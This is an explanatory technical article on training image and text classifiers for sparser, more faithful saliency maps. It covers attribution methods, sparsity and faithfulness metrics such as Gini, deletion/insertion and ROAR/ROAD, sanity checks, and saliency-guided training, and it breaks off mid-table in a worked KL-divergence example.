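# Training Models for Sparser and More Faithful Saliency Maps Without Human Annotations

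## What is saliency regularization without human annotations?

A saliency map scores how much each part of an input mattered to a model's prediction. For an image, the parts are usually pixels, and the scores are drawn as a heat map over the picture. For a text, they are words. Saliency regularization means training a neural network so that its saliency maps have some desired property, such as high scores for only a few pixels. In the version without human annotations, nobody marks which pixels should matter. The training images still have ordinary class labels, such as "cat" or "gazelle", but training encourages the same general property in every image's map.

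Researchers want sparser saliency maps for two reasons. A map with a few clear highlights is easier to read than a speckled one, and it may also show more accurately what the model did. Anyone can see whether a map is easier to read, but establishing that it is more accurate is much harder, and this is the main difficulty of the subject.

### From a tiny image to integrated gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a set of 5×5-pixel images in two classes. In every image of class 1, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row have three different colours. In class 2, neither condition holds. A network can therefore classify these images by checking either the corners or the top row, and the other 18 pixels don't help. Ross and colleagues trained a small network, and its saliency maps had high scores at the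 corners, which showed that it had learned the corner rule. It learned the same rule whenever they restarted training from new random weights. Accuracy alone could not have revealed which rule the network had learned, since both fit the data equally well.

Those maps were input gradients, the derivatives of the model's output with respect to its input. An input gradient has one number for each colour channel of each pixel, which measures how fast the output changes as the pixel's value in that channel changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated the method with a linear model, $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$, where $I$ is the image, $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, $w_c$ holds one weight per pixel and $b_c$ is a constant. The size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. Near any particular image $I_0$, a linear function approximates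 a deep network, and the weights of that function are the derivatives $\partial S_c / \partial I$ at $I_0$. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network.

The input gradient is limited because it describes the function only very close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0,t)$. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, so $x$ receives no attribution, even though the output depends only on $x$. This problem is usually called saturation.

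Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It averages the gradients along the straight path from baseline to input and multiplies by the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, $i$ indexes the features, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturated example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 1/2, by the difference between input and baseline, 2, gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

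The choice of baseline limits which pixels can receive a nonzero score. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero for every black pixel, so its score is always zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes the same effect in maps that multiply gradients by pixel values. A classifier could correctly recognize a black ball on a white background, but the map would never highlight the ball.

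Their own method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes an input gradient for each copy and averages the results. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weighting each by its average gradient for the chosen class. This produces a coarse highlighted region instead of scores for single pixels.

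### Why the maps look noisy

For a photograph and a network trained in the ordinary way, the input gradient tends to show scattered bright specks, generally denser around the object but with many on the background.

Smilkov and colleagues favour the explanation that the specks appear because the derivative fluctuates sharply over tiny distances, though they acknowledge that the network may really rely on scattered pixels. To show the fluctuations, they moved in small steps from an image to a slightly noisy copy that no person could distinguish from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed a great deal. Networks with ReLU units consist of many linear pieces, and the slope jumps from one piece to the next. Ordinary training rewards correct outputs and does nothing to keep the slopes smooth. *Saliency strikes back*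 (2023) traces much of the high-frequency noise to max-pooling, a layer that passes on only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Networks that used average-pooling instead had less of this noise.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tested the idea that the specks are informative. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with a 10-by-10 patch of random noise. The patch carried no information about the class, and test accuracy barely changed, but the saliency maps were still nonzero on the patch. Kim and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can be untruthful. Their own hypothesis suggests another reading, because they argue that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features on the way to the output. If they are right, the output may vary a little with the patch even though the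 patch is useless for the task, and the nonzero scores would correctly reflect that influence. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats it as uncertain whether gradient noise reflects features of the learned model or limits of the method.

One of the two ways to respond is to change the explanation method and leave the network alone, as SmoothGrad and integrated gradients do. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a noise-smoothed version of the model, so strictly speaking, its map describes that smoothed version rather than the model used to make predictions.

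The other response is to change the network. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, show with a one-layer model why this could work. Let $f(x) = H(w^\top x)$, where $w$ is a weight vector and $H$ a smooth activation function. The input gradient is $H'(w^\top x)\,w$, and for two nearby inputs $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ the gradients differ by at most

$$\Big(\sup_z |H''(z)|\Big)\, \|w\|^2\, \|\tilde{x} - x\|$$

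How much the map fluctuates therefore depends on the curvature of the activation and the size of the weights. Training determines the weights and, in a deep network, also shapes the curvature of the whole function. In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images sharpened the maps even before any averaging, and they suggested training with an explicit penalty on the size of the derivatives.

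### Putting the map into the training objective

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, write the general form as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta; X, y) + \lambda\, \Omega(\Phi(\theta, X))$$

$\theta$ is the network's weights, $X$ the training inputs and $y$ their labels. $\mathcal{L}$ is the task loss, which is low when the network predicts the labels well. $\Phi(\theta, X)$ is the table of attributions from the chosen saliency method, with one score per feature per input. $\Omega$ reduces that table to a single number, which is high when the maps are bad by the chosen standard. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the maps count relative to the task loss. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training, and raising it gives better maps by that standard but a higher task loss. Since $\Phi$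 depends on $\theta$, the optimizer can improve the maps only by changing the network.

Everything then turns on where $\Omega$ gets its standard. Ross and colleagues took theirs from people. An annotator supplies a mask $A$, with $A_{nd} = 1$ wherever feature $d$ should be irrelevant to example $n$, and the penalty is

$$\sum_n \sum_d \Big( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \Big)^2$$

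where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The term punishes large input gradients inside the mask and ignores everything outside it. When Ross and colleagues masked the corners of their 5-by-5 images, the network switched to the top-row rule. This took masks for about 5% of the dataset, or for only 50 images if every training batch included some masked ones.

An annotation-free term replaces the mask with a general preference about what attributions should look like. One of Erion and colleagues' penalties adds up the differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth maps. Another rewards a high Gini index, a measure of inequality that approaches 1 when one feature has all the attribution, and so favours reliance on few features. Neither penalty needs a target value for any pixel. Ross and colleagues' formula also becomes annotation-free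 if every entry of $A$ is 1, since it then shrinks all input gradients.

A general preference cannot supply knowledge of the task. Ross and colleagues also made a version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a 4-by-4-pixel grey square in one corner of each image. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network scored 55% on the test images, compared with 96% on plain MNIST. Masks over the squares fixed this. There is no reason to expect a preference for sparsity to do the same, because a network that uses only the square depends on fewer pixels than one that uses the digit.

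Human masks may help partly for a more generic reason than the human knowledge in them, though. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, which Quintin discusses in a roundup of papers on training with explanations, studied networks that answer questions about pictures. Random cues improved these networks about as much as human ones did. Quintin's best guess is that the random cues shrank the gradients and made the networks smoother, which would be a generic and unintended form of regularization.

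### Sparse, stable, plausible and faithful

Papers in this field often speak of "better" saliency maps, and the word covers at least four properties.

A saliency map is sparse when its scores are concentrated on a few features. Sparsity depends only on the scores, so computing it doesn't require the model. Setting all but the top 5% of the scores to zero makes a map sparser but provides no new information about the model.

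A saliency map is stable if small changes to the image leave it mostly the same. Bhusal and colleagues measure both how much the map changes when they add noise to the image and how much it changes relative to the change in the model's output. Stability alone is also easy to achieve, since a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the prediction.

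The 5-by-5 images show that a saliency map can be sparse and plausible without being faithful. A map that highlighted only the three middle pixels of the top row would be sparse, and it would be plausible to a person who knew the dataset, because those pixels do separate the classes. But it would be unfaithful to the network that Ross and colleagues first trained, because that network used the corners.

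Real methods can behave similarly. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, produces some of the sharpest-looking maps. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a photograph of a cat and a dog and got nearly the same map whether they requested one for "cat" or "dog". Kim and colleagues cite a proof that the method partly reconstructs the input image, and this reconstruction is unrelated to the network's decision.

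Asking people to rate the maps does not solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures plausibility, because someone who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would not need the map. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the model when punctuation is highlighted and would make better decisions, even though every map is unfaithful. Researchers instead rely on indirect checks, such as deleting the high-scored features or randomizing the model's weights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these checks rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, and it calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

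### The regularized model is a different model

An ordinary network may have speckled saliency maps while a second one, trained with $\lambda > 0$, has clean ones. The two networks have different weights and compute different functions, so it is unclear what we learn from the cleaner maps.

The map produced after regularization may describe the original network's behaviour more accurately, if the penalty removed only meaningless variation in the derivatives and left the predictions dependent on the same pixels. It may instead accurately describe new behaviour. When Ross and colleagues masked the corners, the maps moved to the top row because the network had changed its rule, so the new maps did not describe the original network.

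It may also be neither, as saturation shows. At $x = 2$, the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has a derivative of zero, even though its output depends entirely on $x$. A network can therefore lower a penalty on its input gradients by becoming flat around the training images, while still relying on the pixels whose scores have vanished. Integrated gradients make this harder because completeness fixes the sum of the scores, but it doesn't determine how that sum is divided among the inputs. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, integrated gradients attribute the whole output to $x_1$, while an older method from economics splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between those answers somewhat subjective.

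Quintin is more hopeful, and thinks it is probably a good idea to fit a network to its saliency method, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce the most interpretable network possible. This is a reasonable argument for developers who will deploy the regularized network, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use. Quintin also proposes stress-testing the saliency method by penalizing the network for using any of the features that could solve the task, then measuring how much accuracy remains. Any remaining accuracy must come from information the saliency method missed.

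Four families of annotation-free method face this difficulty, though some shape the map without an explicit $\Omega$. Saliency-guided training masks the features with the lowest gradients and penalizes any resulting change in the output. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) proposed it in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*. Direct attribution penalties, such as those of Erion and colleagues, add a term for the map's sparsity or smoothness to the loss. Adversarial training perturbs each training input, within a small limit, to raise the loss as much as possible. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) stress in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* that this method has no explicit objective for interpretability. Consistency training flips or crops an image and requires the map to flip or crop with it, a property called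 equivariance.

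## How are the sparsity and faithfulness of a saliency map measured?

Recent papers often report one number for a map's sparsity and another for its faithfulness. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) measure sparsity with the Gini index and faithfulness with a deletion test called ROAD. Bhusal and colleagues use the same two measures.

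### The Gini index

To compute the Gini index of a map with $d$ features, take the absolute value of every score and sort the results from smallest to largest. If $\phi_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest and $\|\phi\|_1$ is the sum of them all, the index is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\phi_{(k)}}{\|\phi\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

The first fraction is one feature's share of the total attribution. The second is a weight that, when there are many features, is close to 1 for the smallest score and close to 0 for the largest. The sum therefore shrinks, and the index rises, when attribution moves towards the highest-scoring features.

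Suppose four features have attributions 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. They add up to 1, and the weights from smallest score to largest are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, so

$$G = 1 - 2\,(0 \times 0.875 + 0.1 \times 0.625 + 0.2 \times 0.375 + 0.7 \times 0.125) = 1 - 2 \times 0.225 = 0.55$$

If the four scores are equal, each share is 0.25, the sum is 0.5 and the index is 0. If three of the scores are zero and the fourth is not, the index is 0.75. This is the maximum for four features. For $d$ features the maximum is $1 - 1/d$, which is almost 1 for an image with thousands of pixels.

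For ordinary networks, Bhusal and colleagues report an average index of 0.49 for input gradients on CIFAR-10 and 0.54 on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes. For integrated gradients, the averages are 0.61 and 0.77. Part of the 0.77 is probably due to the black backgrounds in Fashion-MNIST pictures and has little to do with what the network learned. Bhusal and colleagues used a black baseline, and integrated gradients always gives a pixel a score of zero when it matches the baseline.

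The index doesn't change if every score doubles, so making a network's gradients uniformly smaller doesn't make its maps count as sparser. It also ignores position, so shuffling the scores among the pixels leaves it the same. Squaring the scores raises it, even though the features keep their order and the model hasn't changed. The attributions above become 0.49, 0.04, 0.01 and 0, and the index goes from 0.55 to 0.69.

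### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion tests in their present form. Until then, researchers had often checked whether a map highlighted the object that a person had marked. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that a network might recognize a car partly by the road under it. A map that correctly highlighted the road would then score lower because the road falls outside the box around the car.

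The deletion test starts with the complete image and the probability that the network gives to its predicted class. The tester sets the highest-scored pixels to a constant value such as zero, records the network's new probability, and repeats this with the next-highest pixels until none remain. Plotting the probability against the fraction of pixels removed gives a curve. If the map ranks the pixels well, the probability drops early, so the area under the curve is small.

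The insertion test instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, again from highest score to lowest. The probability should rise early, so a larger area under the probability curve is better.

A model with four features shows the arithmetic. Let its score be

$$0.1 + 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0d$$

where each feature is 1 when present and 0 when deleted. With all four present, the score is 1.0.

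| Order of deletion | None deleted | 1 deleted | 2 deleted | 3 deleted | All deleted | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3375 |
| d, c, b, a | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7625 |

The area is measured under straight lines joining the five points, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1. For the first row it is $(1.0/2 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1/2)/4 = 0.3375$. No order gives a smaller area on this model, because the first row's order removes the largest remaining contribution at each step. Random orders average 0.55.

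Inserting the features in the order a, b, c, d gives scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, with an area of 0.7625. These are the scores in the second row of the table, in reverse. This holds for any model if both tests use the same replacement for missing features, because inserting features in one order produces the same inputs as deleting them in the reverse order.

The deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the attributions. The attributions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0) and their squares have the same deletion area, even though the squares have a higher Gini index. A map can therefore become much sparser without changing its result on either test.

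For the insertion test, Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred image, because revealing pixels on a plain canvas creates sharp edges that can mislead the network. If the visible region happens to be oval, for example, the network may classify it as a balloon. For the deletion test, they replaced pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in the detail of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

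The two tests can also favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion scores improved when maps became sharper, while insertion scores improved when they became more spread out. It argues that deletion is preferable because it starts near a real photograph, whereas its insertion test starts from a black image. The argument is reasonable, but it also favours the paper's own saliency method, which does best on deletion, while RISE does well on insertion.

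A common compromise is to subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does. In the four-feature example, the best order gets $0.7625 - 0.3375 = 0.425$ and the reverse order gets $-0.425$. The same paper produces its maps by optimizing these two areas. Such maps should score well if the optimizer works, so their score is weaker evidence that they are faithful under any other definition.

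### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, researchers often select a set of words and compare the prediction with and without them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits DeYoung and colleagues with codifying the two measures. Let $X$ be the full text, $R$ the words with the highest scores and $f(\cdot)_j$ the probability of the predicted class $j$. In the notation of Ismail and colleagues,

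$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(X)_j - f(X - R)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(X)_j - f(R)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected words are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected words remain, and lower is better, despite the name. If a map selects a and b in the four-feature model, comprehensiveness is $1.0 - 0.2 = 0.8$ and sufficiency is $1.0 - 0.9 = 0.1$. Ismail and colleagues computed both with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and combined the results into one number.

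They also gave the words random scores as a control. On comprehensiveness, random scores did worse than every saliency method on all three datasets. On sufficiency, where lower is better, random scores did better than every method on two of them. On e-SNLI, where the network judges whether one sentence follows from another, random scores got 0.366 and the saliency methods got between 0.387 and 0.476. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, random scores got 0.003 and the saliency methods got between 0.004 and 0.012. Ismail and colleagues suspect that cutting a sentence down to a few words has an adversarial effect on the network. If so, the sufficiency score partly measures how the network handles fragments, not just how well the chosen words explain its predictions.

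Papers differ on whether a higher or lower deletion or insertion score is better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) runs both tests on language models but records how often the predicted class changes. With that measure, a larger deletion area and a smaller insertion area are better, which is the reverse of the usual rule.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists another measure, which checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Integrated gradients always pass this check because they satisfy completeness, so passing is not evidence that they are faithful.

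### Masked images are unlike the training images

Random words scoring well on sufficiency is one example of a more general problem with removing parts of an input. A network trained on whole photographs has not been trained on ones with half their pixels painted grey. If its prediction changes sharply, the missing pixels may have been important, or the picture may be too unlike the training images.

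In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a constant value. A standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on clean images to 0.5% on the altered ones, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, so most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the images being unfamiliar.

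Their remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute a saliency map for every training and test image and replace the top-scored pixels, from 10% to 90% of the image, with the average colour. Then they train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat the training and measurement five times at each percentage because training results vary. Lower accuracy counts in favour of the saliency method.

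Hooker and colleagues tested retraining on an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They removed features in the order of the worst possible ranking, which put the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which wrongly made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

In ROAR tests on three sets of photographs, input gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of the image did much better. One averages the squared gradients, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

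However, ROAR tests a network that didn't produce the maps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been uninformative, or the new network may have found the same information elsewhere. For example, in the 5-by-5 images of Ross and colleagues, a perfect map of their first network highlights the four corners. If someone removes the corners from every image and retrains, the new network can use the top row and lose no accuracy. ROAR would give the map a poor score, even though the map is correct for the first network.

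Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) introduce ROAD ("remove and debias") in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. The test keeps the original network and makes the altered images less strange by filling in each missing pixel from its neighbours and adding a little noise, a procedure called noisy linear imputation. To see whether retraining was still necessary, the researchers ranked saliency methods with and without it. The rank correlation between the two results was 0.84 when they removed the most important pixels first and 0.94 when they removed the least important first. ROAD can therefore substitute for the retrained version with less computation, though agreement between two tests doesn't show that either measures faithfulness.

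Both probably share a bias towards maps that mark large blocks rather than scattered pixels. A network can roughly infer an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large missing block. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two kinds of random removal on photographs of birds. Retrained networks had 71% accuracy when half the pixels were removed in scattered positions, but 28% when the missing half was a single rectangle. By ROAR's standard, random rectangles are therefore far better explanations than random pixels, although neither depends on the network.

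They then blurred existing saliency maps. The blur used only the map, with no access to the image, the label or the network, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, it could not add information about the network. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. A filter that spreads out the highest scores improved ROAR in 74 and ROAD in 76. Some of the differences were small, and results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, but the overall trend was clear. A training method could therefore improve its ROAD result just by making maps smoother.

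Song and colleagues also give a two-pixel example in which a map with no information about the model gets a better ROAR result than a map with some. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first pixel. The model marks one pixel as important, and is equally likely to mark either one, regardless of the image. If a map ranks the marked pixel top, removing the top-ranked pixel removes the information about the label only half the time. A map that always ranks the first pixel top gets a better ROAR result because that information is always removed, but this map is the same whichever pixel the model marks.

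### Three ways to remove a pixel from MNIST

Most photographs offer no obvious way to make a pixel uninformative, but MNIST has a natural choice because its digits are white on a black background. Ismail and colleagues used this to compare three ways of removing the highest-scored pixels, all on one ordinarily trained network. They replaced the pixels with black, with the average pixel value, or with the average value followed by retraining, as in ROAR. The three accuracy curves differed. Ismail and colleagues treated the black replacement as the ground truth and concluded that deletion tests may be unreliable on data where nobody knows what an uninformative pixel looks like.

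The comparison shows that the choice of removal method can change the result even when the network is the same. 

Even setting pixels to black gives a doubtful ground truth. Turning white pixels black can create evidence as well as remove it, since an 8 without its left side looks like a 3. A background pixel is already black, so deleting it changes nothing, even if the network relied on it being black.

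*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the rankings of saliency methods by deletion and insertion are also highly sensitive to the choice of replacement. In the example of the black ball on a white background, deletion with black leaves the ball unchanged, so a map that highlights the ball gets no credit, while deletion with white or grey would erase it. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements. This makes it harder for a method to score well because of one lucky choice, but the average of three imperfect replacements is not necessarily correct.

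### Randomizing the weights and the labels

Another approach changes the network instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map meant to explain what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed.

The weight-randomization test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, from the output layer towards the input. After each step, it recomputes the map and compares it with the original. A second version randomizes only one layer at a time, while all the other layers keep their trained weights.

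In the label-randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffle the labels of the training images and train a network until it correctly predicts more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Since these labels no longer relate to the images, the network can only memorize them, and its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. They then compare this network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

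Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however many layers had random weights. This kind of failure shows that a map depends mostly on something other than what the network learned, such as the edges in the image or the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to an edge detector, which can draw a convincing outline of a bird without using any network. The outline may coincide with what the network used, but it can't help anyone find a fault in the network.

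Whether integrated gradients pass this test depends on whether the scores keep their signs. The outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of the absolute scores stayed similar. The rank correlation of the signed scores, however, fell to about zero almost at once. The method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and a baseline, so the shape of the input remains visible even when the gradients are random.

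A method can pass this test without producing faithful maps. One that returned fresh random noise each time would pass. So would one that correctly ranked the features of the four-feature model from its weights and then reversed the ranking, because its map would change whenever the weights changed. That map would still have the worst possible deletion area, 0.7625.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that noise is a problem for real methods too. One of the usual similarity measures, SSIM, contains the factor

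$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of matching patches in the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is near zero and so is the factor. A noisy method can therefore get an excellent score because its maps never resemble each other much. Binder and colleagues think this helps to explain why plain gradients do so well. In their own occlusion test, which covered the highest-scored regions with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, the opposite of the randomization result.

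They also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when weights are randomized. If only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still don't respond to whatever they didn't respond to before, such as the surface of a lake, and a correct map should keep giving it a low score. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. They prove that, with random weights, a group of units has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from another group of the same size whose activations are at least ten times as large. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomizing that layer may barely change the output.

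Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a map at all, but that it shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, and it also applies to regularized networks, whose maps may be less noisy to begin with. Their occlusion test isn't neutral either, since they acknowledge that it relies on implausible images and that covering regions differently would change the results.

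In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) question the choice of images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a random network and a trained one may both respond mainly to the digit. Similar maps would then be correct for both networks and could not be used to judge the saliency method.

To avoid this, Yona and Greenfeld placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups of classes, so it had to use the espresso and ignore the baboon. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients now both highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. Both methods passed, so they suspect the test is too weak to separate most methods.

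Their result doesn't fully establish that Guided Backpropagation is faithful. The method's maps for the two classes barely differed in Selvaraju and colleagues' photograph of a cat and a dog, where the network had no reason to ignore either animal. Guided Backpropagation may therefore show that a network ignores a region altogether, but not which region supports which class. Yona and Greenfeld propose comparing saliency methods one task at a time, on artificial tasks whose design determines which regions a correct map must highlight.

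## How does saliency-guided training work, and what did it improve?

Saliency-guided training teaches a network to keep its output the same when the features with the lowest gradients are masked. Ismail and colleagues presented it in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Other researchers use the name differently. *SAGE* (Crum, Sweet and Czajka, 2025), for example, uses it for methods that train a network on what people look at. The 2021 method uses the network's own gradients to choose which features to mask.

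### One training step

For each batch of training examples, the algorithm goes through five steps:

1. Run the inputs $X$ through the network and compute the gradient of the output with respect to every feature.
2. Sort the features of each example by their gradients.
3. Replace the $k$ lowest features with uninformative values, which gives a masked copy $\tilde{X}$.
4. Run the masked copy through the network and measure how far its output differs from the original output.
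5. Update the weights to reduce the ordinary task loss plus $\lambda$ times this difference.

The loss for $n$ examples is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(X_i), y_i) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(X_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(\tilde{X}_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $y_i$ is the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the task loss. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$, which compares two sets of class probabilities. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart.

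The gradients in step 1 only determine which features to mask. The optimizer doesn't differentiate them again, since a sorted list of positions has no useful derivative. This makes the method simpler than Ross and colleagues' penalty, which contains the input gradients and so requires second derivatives.

The replacement values depend on the kind of data. In an image, each masked pixel gets a random value for every colour channel, within that channel's range. Masked features in a time series also get random values within their range. For text, Ismail and colleagues tried removing the words or replacing them with a token for unknown words, a separator token, a random word, or the previous high-gradient word. The last option gave the best results on the three datasets they used. For example, if "superb" and "dull" have the highest gradients in "Superb acting saves a dull plot", the masked version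 is "Superb superb superb superb dull dull". This keeps the sentence's length, but the network receives extra copies of the high-gradient words in the masked positions rather than no information.

Ismail and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ throughout. They masked 50% of the pixels in every image experiment (392 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit) and 60% to 80% of the words in a text.

### Lowest value or closest to zero?

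Since gradients can be negative, "lowest" is ambiguous. In their formal description, Ismail and colleagues sort the gradients in ascending order, which puts the most negative one first. But in their discussion, they treat features with gradients near zero as uninformative, and finding those requires sorting by absolute value. It is unclear from their supplement which version they used.

Suppose a model's output has gradients of 3, 0.3 and −2 with respect to three features. Sorting by value ranks the third feature lowest, so the algorithm masks it first even though it is the second most influential. Sorting by absolute value would mask the feature with gradient 0.3 first. The difference could be large in images. If half the pixels have negative gradients, sorting by value and masking 50% removes exactly those pixels, regardless of how much each pixel influences the output.

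Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the method with the same ambiguity. They sort in ascending order because, they say, irrelevant features usually have gradients close to zero. Sorting by absolute value is the more sensible reading because it fits this reason, but someone who follows the notation literally would train a different network.

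### Why this should shrink small gradients

Near a given input, the network is roughly linear, so replacing a feature changes the output by about the feature's gradient times the change in its value. Penalizing the change in the output therefore indirectly penalizes the gradients of the masked features.

The size of the penalty is easiest to see for a model with two classes. Let $z$ be the model's logit, the number that it converts into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If masking changes the logit by a small amount $\Delta z$, the KL divergence is about

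$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,(\Delta z)^2$$

Suppose the logit is $2x_1 + 0.3x_2 - 0.2x_3$. For the input $(1, 1, 1)$, the logit is 2.1 and the probability is about 0.89. The two weak features are $x_2$ and $x_3$, and for simplicity we mask them with 0 instead of a random number.

| Features set to 0 | New logit | Change in logit | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 2.0 | −0.1 | 0.0005 |
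| $x_2$ only | 1.8 | −0.3 | 0.0047 |
| $x_3$ only | 2.3 | +0.2 | 0.0018 |

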